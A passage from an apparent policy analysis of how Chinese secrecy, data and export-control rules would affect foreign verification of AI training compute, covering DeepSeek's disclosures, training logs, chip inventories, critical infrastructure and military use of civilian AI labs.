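The V3 figures are detailed enough for an outsider to check them against one another. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the chip-hours of the main run gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, a plausible rate that is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision. If DeepSeek had reported only a tenth of the hours, each chip would have had to run faster than it physically can. The check can also reveal innocent mistakes. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests AI research tools, includes a statement that V3 took 2,788 million chip-hours in total, a thousand times too many. If that were true, the chips would have run at about 0.03% of their rated speed.

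The V4 report's introduction and training setup don't include enough information to do the same check. But DeepSeek continued to publish settings that a competitor would want, including the peak learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁴), the batch size and two techniques for keeping training stable. It also said it had tested one piece of communication software on Nvidia and Huawei chips, but that doesn't show which chips it used to train the model.

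So DeepSeek now discloses less, mainly by leaving out information that an inspector would use. Secrecy law is not the most obvious explanation, since the rules on science and technology secrets mostly cover techniques, and DeepSeek still publishes many of those. The company may have wanted to avoid American questions about how it got its chips, or officials may have asked it not to advertise how well Chinese chips perform. It may also have tired of arguments about its costs, which had upset stock markets in early 2025.

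One company's reports aren't enough to establish a national trend, and chip-hours were never a standard disclosure. In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens but didn't give chip-hours for the main run. Moonshot AI said it trained Kimi K2 on H800 chips with 15.5 trillion tokens, but it didn't give total chip-hours either. MiniMax gave more detail for one stage of training its M1 model, which took three weeks on 512 H800s at a rental cost of $534,700. Parameter and token counts, the two inputs to the formula, have been much easier to find than hardware records.

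This is decent evidence that the authorities tolerated the publication of totals, but weaker evidence about unreleased models, because all these companies were promoting models they gave away. The legal benefit is also limited to what they published. The draft from the commerce ministry (商务部) exempts public technology, so V4's published learning rate is outside the catalog, but the settings for its unreleased successor may be covered.

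### Which parts of a log would be protected?

The table applies to a private developer with an unreleased model and no government contract. Almost all of these fields are also trade secrets, but the developer can waive that protection.

| Field | Likely category | Reason | Rule or inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computation | Trade secret only | It gives the size of a run without revealing a technique | Inference; no public rule names it |
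| Chip type and hours | Trade secret; sometimes important data | They could expose restricted American chips or the hardware of critical infrastructure | Inference from the national grading standard |
| Timestamps | Trade secret only | Start and end dates reveal little, though a detailed fault log could reveal more | Inference |
| Power draw | Trade secret; possibly important data at critical infrastructure | Frequent readings show how a site operates and when it fails | Inference from the national grading standard |
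| Loss curves | Trade secret; possibly important data | They show how efficiently the developer trains | Inference from the standard's factor on competitiveness |
| Settings | Possibly important data or export-controlled technology | They amount to a recipe | The standard names "important parameters"; applying this to settings is inference |
| Code | Possibly important data; probably export-controlled if it runs a cluster of 10,000 cards or more | A rival could reuse it directly | The standard names source code and the draft catalog names cluster technology; applying them to a given file is inference |
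| Data lists | Up to the grade of the data they describe | They can reveal which protected datasets exist and who holds them | Inference |
| Checkpoints | The same as the weights | Each is a usable copy of the model | The draft catalog names them |

A loss curve plots a model's prediction error during training, and its first point could be useful to an inspector. A new model guesses more or less at random, so if it chooses among 128,000 possible tokens, as V4 does, its error should start near the natural logarithm of that number, about 11.8. A curve that starts at 2 belongs to a model that has already been trained, so an inspector could use it to detect that a developer had split one large run into several. The rest of the curve would show a competitor how much the model improved with each trillion tokens, and the inspector doesn't need it.

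Code is harder to separate from ordinary operating records. The software for a large run has to detect failed chips, move their work elsewhere and resume, which is close to what the draft catalog means by keeping a large cluster running. An error log that records only "chip 4,112 failed at 03:10" would not transfer that technology, but one that includes the program's code might. A developer could avoid the problem by exporting a few columns of numbers instead of the raw log.

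Some of this protection may be temporary. The commerce ministry's spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalog once they were no longer advanced, in answers reprinted by 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Training methods age quickly, so a developer might be free to hand over its settings after a year or two. The total would still show whether the developer had broken the agreement, but the model would already have been in use for some time.

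If officials have classified the project, its settings, code and data lists would probably be secret in their entirety. A bare compute total might not reproduce any secret point, but it would reveal the scale of a program the state wanted to hide, so staff would be taking a serious risk if they released it without asking. Even for an ordinary project, a regulator's copy of the total could be a work secret when the developer's own copy is not.

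Officials have also considered penalties that would not depend on classification. RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), summarizing a Reuters report, described a proposal to make the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offense under the National Security Law of 2015. Settings and training code would fit the term "proprietary model technology" better than a compute total would. The October announcement does not include this offense, but companies that took part in the talks know that officials discussed it.

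### Can a data list give away protected data?

A list of training data normally gives each dataset's name, source and size. Suppose one line reads "fault records, national grid operator, 2019–2025, 12 billion tokens". A foreign government that read this line would not get the fault records, but it would learn that the collection exists, roughly how big it is and which company has a copy to steal. DeepSeek's report on V4 avoids this by describing the training data only in broad categories, such as web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers.

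Chinese authorities sometimes disclose that protected material exists. Beijing, for example, has a public list of secret survey maps. The city's negative list for AI covers training samples, and a catalog of datasets is not a sample. A plain list of public web pages and licensed books should therefore be exportable under the data rules. A developer that works with hospitals, utilities or ministries would have to check each entry, and sometimes consult the body that supplied the data.

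The draft catalog would make these lists more sensitive. To use its exemption for traces of important data of up to 0.1%, a developer would have to know how much important data its training data contains. It would presumably write a document that identifies and measures each protected dataset, which a foreign intelligence service would want. Licensing decisions could also leak information. If the ministry blocked a sale and cited training on core data, the buyer would learn, without seeing a list, that the training data included core data.

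Officials seem more worried about training data than about descriptions of it. During the summer talks with AI companies, the commerce ministry raised the possibility of limiting transfers of key training data abroad, according to OODA Loop. An inspector would need only the token count. A developer might want to keep the list of data sources private for other reasons, for instance if it included pirated books or text generated by an American competitor's model.

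### When harmless figures add up

Suppose the developer of the 60-billion-parameter model declares that the run took 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations, that it used 10 million chip-hours, and that the chips were a new Chinese design. US officials could combine these facts, even though each seems harmless alone, to calculate that the chip sustained 400 trillion operations per second in real training. That would help them judge how far behind Chinese chips are. With similar figures from every large site, they could also subtract declared training from China's published national computing capacity and ask what the remaining chips were doing.

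Both secrecy law and the national grading standard have rules on combined data that address this kind of aggregation. But under the standard's guidance on derived data, data may also get a lower grade once the sensitive details are removed, so a developer could argue that a single total should have a lower grade than the log behind it.

None of these rules has a public threshold for computing records, though officials have set thresholds for some other data. The industrial guidelines that MLex summarized count sensitive personal data on more than 100,000 people as important data, and they require companies to flag personal data on more than 10 million. Developers have no comparable figure for how many training runs' chip-hours they can safely combine.

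The rules are also written for cases where someone in China holds the combined data. A foreign inspectorate could receive individually harmless declarations from fifty companies and combine them in its own offices, where Chinese regulators could not stop it. Officials who foresaw this would have to object to the first declaration.

The simplest precaution would be to declare the total without the chip type and hours. But those figures made it possible to check V3's numbers, and without them an inspector would have to take the total on trust. To avoid that, the inspector could have software compare the figures inside China and release only the result. Otherwise, the developer can't let a foreigner check the total against the chip type and hours without also revealing how fast its chips are.

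## Would chip inventories and data-center hardware be protected?

An inspector can't check a declared training total without knowing which chips the operator has. A list of chips seems like the easiest item to hand over because it reveals nothing about how to build a model. No public Chinese catalog or proposed export control appears to name chip inventories, so officials would probably judge one by how detailed it is and how much of the country it covers. The table assumes commercial operators with no military work, and its last column is inference.

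| Level of detail | What is public | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| National total | Official figures, several times a year | None |
| Company total | Contracted capacity, reported orders, outside estimates | Trade secret; possibly important data for a "key enterprise" |
| Site total | Names of many sites; some tenders with chip models and quantities | Trade secret; probably important data at critical information infrastructure |
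| Serial numbers with locations | Apparently nothing | As for site totals at a single site; important data or a state secret for the whole country |

### What is already public

Officials can hardly classify China's total AI computing capacity, because the industry ministry announces it at press conferences. Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, reported that it reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. The ministry's figure for March was 1,882, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gave 2,185 for June and an official target of 9,800 for 2030.

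The national total is not much help to an inspector. The 20,000 chips in the hypothetical data center come to 20 EFLOPS, less than 1% of the September figure. The National Institute of Data Development, another official body, put capacity at the end of June at 2,400 EFLOPS, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). That is 215 EFLOPS more than the ministry's figure for the same date, a difference equal to more than ten such data centers. Provincial figures are more useful. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 284 working data centers and 65.51 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of 2025. A 20-EFLOPS site would be almost a third of that capacity, and hard to hide if the province's figures were complete.

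Company totals are less complete, and most describe plans. China Daily reported that China Mobile, a state-owned carrier, has contracted AI data centers totaling more than 7 gigawatts. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would power 3.5 million of the hypothetical chips. The national total is equivalent to only about 2.6 million, so much of China Mobile's capacity is presumably unbuilt. ChinaTechNews.com's *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026) relayed a report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards, which Nvidia could not promise to deliver. According to AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), DeepSeek was ordering 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a site in Inner Mongolia. Neither report shows what the companies have installed.

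Chinese authorities publish some information about individual data centers. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市2026年度重点行业领域节能监察单位名单* (2026), a list of businesses due for energy inspections, names data centers and their operators, including a Tencent AI computing center. The commission's covering notice, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), requires checks on computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks. The list doesn't include chip counts, but an inspector could start a list of Shanghai's large sites from it.

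Tender notices sometimes give chip quantities. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company filings, which found projects worth over 23 billion yuan designed around restricted Nvidia chips. That sum includes buildings, power systems and unfinished projects, and Reuters could not establish whether thousands of chips intended for a site in Gansu had arrived. By contrast, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on a US trade blacklist called the Entity List, posted a record on October 21 of buying two H200 chips for 874,700 yuan and named the seller, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). A supercomputing center in Jinan, also under US sanctions, published an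 award notice that named Nvidia products but gave the quantity only as "one batch", as Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported.

Nobody seems to publish chip serial numbers, which a manufacturer can match to the buyers it supplied. If a list of serial numbers also gave each chip's location, a saboteur could use it to find the chips.

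Chinese authorities already have parts of a national inventory. Cloud companies that join Shanghai's computing platform must report the type and scale of their computing resources, according to a 2026 notice by two city agencies on gov.cn. The industry ministry announced in September that it now monitors computing power nationwide, though it could treat the detailed results as a work secret.

### Why chips became sensitive

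The United States began restricting sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in 2022, and the make of a chip has been politically sensitive ever since. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. But the research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia accounted for 34% of AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to AsiaOne. The figures measure different things because Nvidia's statements concern what it can sell directly. A complete inventory would show how many chips had reached China by other routes, including smuggling.

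A chip inventory would also show how many chips China can make. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out by August 2026, but that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), practitioners at a Shanghai conference described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the world's best. Huawei compensates by linking up to 8,192 chips into one system.

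American strategists would like to know how fast that output is growing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimated that if Washington strictly enforced its chip controls, the United States would have 12 times as much computing power as China in 2027. By 2030 it would have 17 times as much if Chinese production grew slowly, but only 5 times as much if it grew quickly. An accurate annual count of Ascend chips would show which path China was on and how well the controls were working.

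Beijing has its own reasons to care whether a data center's chips are foreign. In November 2025, Reuters reported guidance that new data centers with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators ordered those less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Yet a year later, Reuters found local government-backed ventures among the buyers planning projects with Nvidia hardware. Some of those projects may predate the guidance or fall outside it. But an operator that had quietly kept its Nvidia chips would have to worry about both Chinese and American officials seeing its inventory.

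### What an honest inventory could cost

A Chinese company that declares restricted chips gives Washington evidence against itself and its suppliers. When the university in Xi'an published its chip purchase, it also named the little-known seller. According to Rhodium Group, the US Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. A Chinese cloud company added to the list would have much more trouble buying American technology.

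Rented chips carry a similar risk. Graylin and colleagues wrote that training the most advanced Chinese models still relied largely on foreign chips that developers reached through partners abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the American response, a rule in force since November 19. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which the US government calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. If the hypothetical chip performs its 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, it scores 16,000, so the rule would apply above 750 chips.

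Data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Morrison Foerster also considers the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable. A Chinese developer that truthfully declared the chips it rented in Malaysia in 2025 might therefore get the data-center operator into trouble. An inspector could instead ask the operator for a list of chips. China would have much less legal control over a foreign company's records than over the developer's copies in China.

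None of this involves classification, but a company in this position might welcome a ruling that its ledger was secret, because the law would then require it to refuse inspectors access. An inspector who is refused on security grounds can't easily tell whether security is the real reason. Beijing could probably get more candor by insisting that nobody use declarations to enforce export controls, but Washington would find it hard to promise to ignore a smuggled chip once it had the serial number.

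### Have officials stopped publishing?

Foreigners have lost access to some Chinese records. MERICS (2024), a German research institute, found that Wind, China's leading financial data provider, had cut foreign access starting in 2022. Qichacha and Tianyancha, two company databases that would help an inspector work out who owns a data center, had shut out foreign users. MERICS also reported a partial suspension of foreign subscriptions to CNKI, the main academic database, though subscribers reportedly regained access by April 2024. The science ministry had stopped publishing the value of major research grants after 2019.

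*Mitigating Missingness in Analysing Chinese Policy* (Brussee 2024) found that the publication of official documents rose until the mid-to-late 2010s and then began to fall. The decline started before the 2022 chip controls, so it can't be mainly a response to them. A Wall Street Journal analysis, relayed by the Living Library, found that officials had stopped publishing hundreds of data points, mostly without explanation, as the economy ran into trouble. If officials mainly suppress bad news, they have no reason yet to suppress figures on computing capacity, which more than doubled in a year. That might change if a chip shortage stopped capacity from growing.

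The evidence above concerns Chinese data in general. The closest parallel in computing is the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, on which China once had more machines than any other country. By 2022 specialists believed that China had built at least two machines fast enough to compete for first place, but their operators had not entered them. Outside observers usually attribute this to fear of further American sanctions. China has not become as secretive about AI hardware so far. The ministry was still announcing totals in October 2026, and a blacklisted university was still posting the price of its chips. Buyers may have moved their more sensitive purchases out of public tenders, but those purchases would be hard to detect.

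### Critical information infrastructure

A data center's hardware records would get more protection if officials had designated the site as critical information infrastructure. The State Council's 2021 regulations on such infrastructure cover important networks and systems in telecoms, energy, transport, finance, government services and several other fields. Each sector's regulator writes the criteria for designation, which include how much damage a failure or data leak would do. It then notifies the operator and the public security ministry of the result.

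The regulations don't provide for a public list of designated critical systems, nor do they declare designations to be state secrets. An unpublished secrecy catalog might do so, and a full list of the country's critical systems would be an obvious candidate for secrecy. An inspector should assume that the operator knows its status and may be unwilling to disclose it. The operator might then refuse a request for its network layout by citing a designation that the inspector can't confirm.

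Designation makes a site's hardware and supply-chain records more likely to count as important data. Operators also need a security review before they buy equipment that may affect national security, and they must sign confidentiality agreements with their suppliers. Beijing has used these powers to ban products made by Micron, an American chipmaker, from critical infrastructure, according to StratNews Global's *China Orders State-Funded Data Centres To Use Domestic AI Chips*. Nobody may probe a designated system for weaknesses without authorization, and officials could apply that rule to monitoring software that an inspector wanted to install.

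An AI cluster that only trains models seems a weak candidate for designation, because the public would barely notice if it failed for a week. A cloud platform that hospitals and banks depend on is a much stronger candidate, and the same company may run both in one building. Designated sites may also come to hold more of the country's AI chips. *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (Ren, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the head of the agency that oversees central state-owned enterprises told them to be key providers of AI computing. Those enterprises include the big telecom carriers, whose networks almost certainly count as critical infrastructure.

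### Collecting supply-chain information for foreigners

Since March 31, 2026, China has also had a regulation on the security of industrial and supply chains. Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026) includes an unofficial translation of the regulation's 18 articles. Under Article 13, the authorities can act against any person or organization that investigates or collects information on supply chains in China in breach of laws, regulations, departmental rules or "relevant state provisions". A chip inventory would ordinarily count as supply-chain information, especially if it lists manufacturers and delivery dates.

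The law firm Dentons, in *Provisions of the State Council on the Security of Industrial and Supply* (2026), calls Article 13 a linking clause, which adds no prohibition of its own and refers back to existing laws on state secrets, data and national security. On that reading, collecting a chip list violates Article 13 only if another rule already prohibits it. I think this is right, but the article's phrase "relevant state provisions" is open-ended and could include rules that foreigners can't read. Faegre Drinker's *China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts* advises foreign companies to check for state secrets and important data before they begin any supply-chain audit. Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* cites a precedent from 2023, when Beijing sanctioned an American data firm for allegedly collecting sensitive information about Xinjiang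 and supporting US sanctions.

The regulation also provides for a list of key sectors, in which ministries will monitor supplies, build reserves and encourage companies to share information. As of August 2026, the ministries had not published the list. Dentons thinks it is fairly likely to include integrated circuits and considers AI worth watching. Yicai Global's *China Rolls Out First Rules on Industrial, Supply Chain Security* also linked the list to sectors with technological bottlenecks, including integrated circuits. If chips are listed, ministries may ask companies for detailed stock figures. That would give the state a better record of chip stocks without making the companies' own copies of those figures secret.

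The purpose of a request may matter more than its content. Dentons warns that a Chinese company that helps carry out a discriminatory foreign measure can end up on a Chinese countermeasures list or be sued by a business that the measure harms. If the hypothetical cloud company gave an Nvidia reseller the serial numbers it requested to satisfy a US chip-tracking requirement, of the kind some members of Congress want, the company could be helping to enforce restrictions that Beijing considers discriminatory. This objection would mostly disappear if the company sent the same serial numbers to an inspectorate under an agreement that China had signed, unless the inspectorate passed them to the US Commerce Department.

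### One company's ledger and the whole country's

I think the case for treating a single commercial site's inventory as an ordinary business record is fairly strong. The cloud company keeps its ledger for accountants, insurers and repair crews. Competitors and public bodies publish similar details in tenders, and any harm from a leak would be mostly indirect. If officials graded every such ledger as important data, the company and thousands of other operators would each have to carry out a formal risk assessment before giving a maintenance contractor a parts list.

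A complete national inventory is different, and it could be short. At 20 EFLOPS per site, 130 sites would account for China's entire reported capacity. A list of those sites with their chip types, quantities and addresses would show how many AI chips Huawei had delivered, how many restricted American chips had entered the country, and which buildings to attack in a war. The secrecy bureau's rules on combined data seem intended to cover such lists.

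What officials publish also suggests what they would protect. They announce total capacity, as Jiangsu's officials did for their province, but these figures don't separate Chinese chips from foreign ones, the kind of breakdown that Beijing's reference rules single out. I would therefore expect officials to classify a national list of chip types and locations as important data at the least, and quite possibly as a state secret. They would have less reason to protect a list that gave only each site's capacity, though an inspector would find that list much harder to check.

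The largest cloud companies fall between these cases. The asset ledger of a company with forty sites across the country is a smaller version of the national list. Without a secrecy classification or a notice from a regulator, the company may conclude that it is free to share the ledger. A cautious company would ask the industry ministry first, and an official there would have little to gain by saying yes.

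## How does military use of civilian AI change the answer?

If a company does no military work, its chip inventory is probably an ordinary business record. American officials are reluctant to assume that any large Chinese technology company stays out of military work because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, facilities and suppliers between the civilian economy and the armed forces. If the same data center trains a chatbot and a targeting system, secrecy could extend well beyond the targeting system to records covering the whole site, including its chip inventory.

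### How military-civil fusion works

In 1978, Deng Xiaoping began by encouraging defense factories to make civilian goods. The present policy dates from 2007, and under Xi Jinping it has mostly meant getting civilian companies and universities to supply the armed forces. *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* (Liao and Arostegui, 2026) describes how the military opened online procurement platforms, set pricing rules for civilian contractors and published catalogs of the equipment it wanted. The number of listed civilian companies that supply the military rose from 25 in 2014 to 143 in 2024, according to a brokerage's count cited by the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2025).

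The policy also pools facilities and research. In Chengdu and Xi'an, local governments give private defense companies laboratory space and shared equipment. Defense institutes, universities and private companies have formed alliances to work on quantum technology, lasers and other fields, according to Xinmin Weekly. There is much less evidence of shared computing. *Military-Civil Fusion in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, an unsigned web article from k4i, reports that the current plan calls for shared civilian and defense infrastructure, but no public record appears to identify a commercial AI cluster that the military rents. Universities are a better-documented channel for chips. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted at least 56 restricted American-designed chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between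 July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The fact sheet found that academic status helped obscure ties to military and intelligence bodies.

Companies that research or produce weapons, or build classified computer systems, must hold a secrecy qualification. In a 2021 guide, the law firm Han Kun set out the conditions for weapons work. The company may have no foreign controlling shareholder or direct foreign investment, and at most 20% indirect foreign investment. Its executives and the staff on secret projects must be Chinese nationals who have neither permanent residence abroad nor a foreign spouse. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, would probably struggle to qualify in its own name.

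Many suppliers don't need the weapons qualification. Under the rules Han Kun describes, companies that make main systems need it, but a secrecy agreement can be enough for less important military equipment. A company that sells the army an ordinary civilian product may only have to sign a promise of confidentiality. A company also doesn't need the qualification if the only secrets in a project are its background, its purpose or the quantity ordered. So a supplier can hold a military secret, such as the size of an order, without a certificate that would alert an inspector.

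Beijing now seldom uses the phrase "military-civil fusion". The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) found that it had become rarer in major policy documents and that listed companies were obscuring the name of a state fund for dual-use technology. The five-year plan that the government issued in March 2026 has a chapter on the subject, which EUCLERA's *15th Five-Year Plan 2026-2030* translates as "Consolidation and Enhancement of the Integrated National Strategies and Strategic Capabilities". *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* argues that Beijing kept the strategy but dropped the phrase because it had become an irritant in relations with Washington. The new chapter supports this view because, according to Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, it is the first under Xi to discuss how the military submits its requirements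 for defense development.

China's military-civil fusion policy still has no statute. Liao and Arostegui write that a draft law has circulated since 2018 but has not been published. The secrecy rules and the contract, not the fusion policy itself, therefore determine whether having a military customer makes a company's files secret.

### What the contract notices show

The best public data come from contract award notices published by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown's CSET, collected 2,857 notices about AI from January 2023 to December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract winners and prices, and checked a sample by hand. They then researched the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts.

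Of the 338 contractors, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions. But their contracts averaged about $170,000, against $747,000 for state-owned enterprises, which earned more than twice as much in total. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its V3 model, $170,000 would pay for at most 85,000 chip-hours, or 3% of what it took to train V3. A contract of this size could pay to adapt an existing model but not to train a frontier one.

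The most successful of these companies, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a well-known AI company, until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate owners included iFlytek executives. An inspector who checked only iFlytek's contracts would miss iFlytek Digital's. Civilian universities also won contracts. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* cites a count of 14 public contracts for Shanghai Jiao Tong University in the same two years, including work on tracking fast-moving targets.

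The study's categories rely on what organizations disclose about themselves, and many of the apparently private companies probably have hidden or informal ties to the state, according to the study. More than a quarter of the notices give no price. The biggest gap is that the data include no classified purchases. The study also notes that a company that does well on a public contract can go on to win others by private invitation. Missing contracts lead to an undercount in a study of the defense industry, but they are a worse problem for an inspector, because if the PLA had paid a leading developer to train a secret model, that contract would almost certainly be among them.

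### Military use of DeepSeek and Qwen

Later investigations looked for particular models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Jerusalem Post. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui for a cyber training range that had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" capabilities. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China's Military AI Wish List*, reviewed thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024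 and found demand for decision-support systems, sensor tools and software that merges data from many sources.

These documents are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but weaker evidence of what it has. Recorded Future (2025) warns that organizations selling generative AI for intelligence work have reason to exaggerate how well it performs. The tenders also reveal little about the developers, since DeepSeek and Alibaba have published many of their models' weights and a contractor can download them without asking. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations (carried in Taipei Times (2025)). That may be true, but a tender that names DeepSeek doesn't show that the company knew about it.

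Military use of a DeepSeek model raises a secrecy-law problem for the company's own weights, logs and chips only if DeepSeek does the military work itself. If a contractor downloads the model and adapts it, those assets are unaffected.

### From the contract to the building

Suppose an army unit hires the developer in the hypothetical data center to adapt its unreleased model using classified maintenance manuals. The developer wants to do the work on 200 of the cloud company's 20,000 chips. The table shows how far secrecy would extend under the published civilian rules, although applying those rules to AI is an inference.

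| Item | When the rules require secrecy | What they permit or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | When the purchase involves a state secret | Keeping only the purpose or quantity secret |
| Adapted weights | When they reproduce or summarize classified material | Weights adapted only on unclassified data, which a military catalog might cover |
| Logs of the adaptation | When an entry reveals something the buyer has classified | Totals, if the buyer treats quantity as secret |
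| Shared cluster | When it stores or processes state secrets | Treating an isolated part as a separate system |
| Building | For rooms set aside to make or store secret files | A wider protected zone, if officials designate one |

The armed forces can depart from all of these rules. Under the state secrets law, the Central Military Commission, which commands them, writes their detailed secrecy rules and the military secrecy catalog. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) reports that separate military regulations, in force since March 2025, also cover confidentiality. The catalog doesn't appear to be public, so the developer would learn what is secret mainly from the contract. Under the secrecy bureau's 2025 provisions, civilian bodies must mark the specific parts of classified research projects and purchases that are secret, wherever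 they can identify them. If the armed forces did the same, the contract might limit secrecy to the manuals and the model's intended use.

Derivative classification would then cover the adapted weights but not the developer's original model, even if that model were installed in secret equipment. The implementing regulations apply secrecy controls to a secret product's components only if those components themselves involve state secrets, and a commercial model in a secret drone is much like a commercial battery.

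The logs are easier to divide into secret and non-secret parts. A list of the manuals would be secret, but an entry showing that the job used 200 chips for 30 days would not summarize their contents, and under the 2025 provisions officials are not supposed to extend classification to such records. At the speeds assumed earlier, the job would take about 2 × 10²³ operations, or 0.2% of the hypothetical cap, so an inspector could safely ignore it if the figure were reliable. But if the army had classified the amount of computing used, the cloud company could not explain what those 200 chips had been doing.

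The rules are strictest for the shared cluster. The law forbids anyone to store or process state secrets on an unclassified system. A classified system must have protection that matches the most sensitive information on it and pass an inspection before use. The developer therefore couldn't just reserve 200 chips in a commercial cloud. It would have to move the work to a classified system or turn part of the cluster into one. If the contract counted as weapons research, the developer also couldn't subcontract the secret work to a cloud company that lacked the required qualification.

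This makes it hard for secrecy rules to extend to a commercial cluster by accident. The company would either keep the secret work out or break the law. The rules could still extend to the cluster if engineers couldn't isolate the 200 chips well enough, because a single classified file would then determine the protection for every machine connected to them. Isolation would probably be hardest for storage and networking equipment, which a cluster's chips normally share. After the job, the company would have to give the equipment security treatment before returning it to ordinary use. An inspector who had selected one of those chips by serial number for a spot check might have to wait.

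The part of a building that must be protected can be as small as a room. Officials must designate places set aside for making or storing secret files as key secrecy sites, and the operator of a site that is itself a state secret can't open it without approval. Wider restrictions depend on whether officials designate the site for protection. According to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on protection of military-industrial facilities* (2025), regulations published that May cover buildings used to research, produce, test or store important weaponry. The regulations have been in force since September 2025, and officials protect the sites through zones with controlled entry, according to Xinhua's Chinese summary. A 2017 draft included data centers at defense contractors, but only if they did important weapons work and were on an official protection list. A data center that trains the control software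 for a new missile would be a far more likely candidate for designation than one that adapts a model to answer questions about truck maintenance.

Secrecy rules also apply to staff. Employees in classified positions need approval to travel abroad and face limits on new jobs for a period after they leave those positions. If one engineer both adapted the army's model and ran the commercial training job, the developer would have good reason to keep that engineer away from inspectors, even if the inspectors asked only about the commercial job.

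### Is every frontier lab a potential secret site?

On one view, military-civil fusion makes almost any Chinese frontier lab a potential secret site. The CSET study found hundreds of apparently private suppliers in public records alone. A former chief engineer of China's defense-industry regulator, quoted in Xinmin Weekly, said private companies were moving from supplying parts to helping design whole systems. Inspectors can't read the military catalog or see the classified contracts, so they could never prove that a lab has no secret work.

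Liao and Arostegui, both at the US Army War College, describe a patchier system. Ten state-owned conglomerates still dominate the defense industry, and licensing, secrecy rules and weak protection of intellectual property keep most private companies out. By 2019 only about 2,000 civilian companies had approval as defense suppliers. The number has grown since, but many of the supposedly private ones are subsidiaries of state conglomerates. One of these subsidiaries, a tendering company that presented itself as a civilian contractor, was implicated in a major leak of classified information in 2024. That case gives military buyers good reason to be careful about which companies they let in.

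The second account fits the evidence on frontier labs better. Most of the known contracts are small, and the companies that win them often adapt models that others have published. The PLA also buys its own hardware. Cheung and Lau report that 100 Trust, a private Shanxi company that builds servers around Huawei chips and can work on classified projects, has sold AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan to the military and other defense bodies. A unit with its own servers can run an open model without involving the developer or a commercial cloud.

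Open release has so far kept military users at a distance from developers, which helps inspectors. That could change if China's best models stopped being open. The October draft would require a license to publish the largest models, and some PLA researchers already worry that open code leaves their systems exposed to manipulation and leaks. If the army wanted a model that existed only on its developer's servers, it would have to bring the developer into the project or take a copy of the weights. The proposed export ban on agents built mainly for defense would add another restriction, but a contract with the army would matter more, because it would give a commercial lab state secrets to protect.

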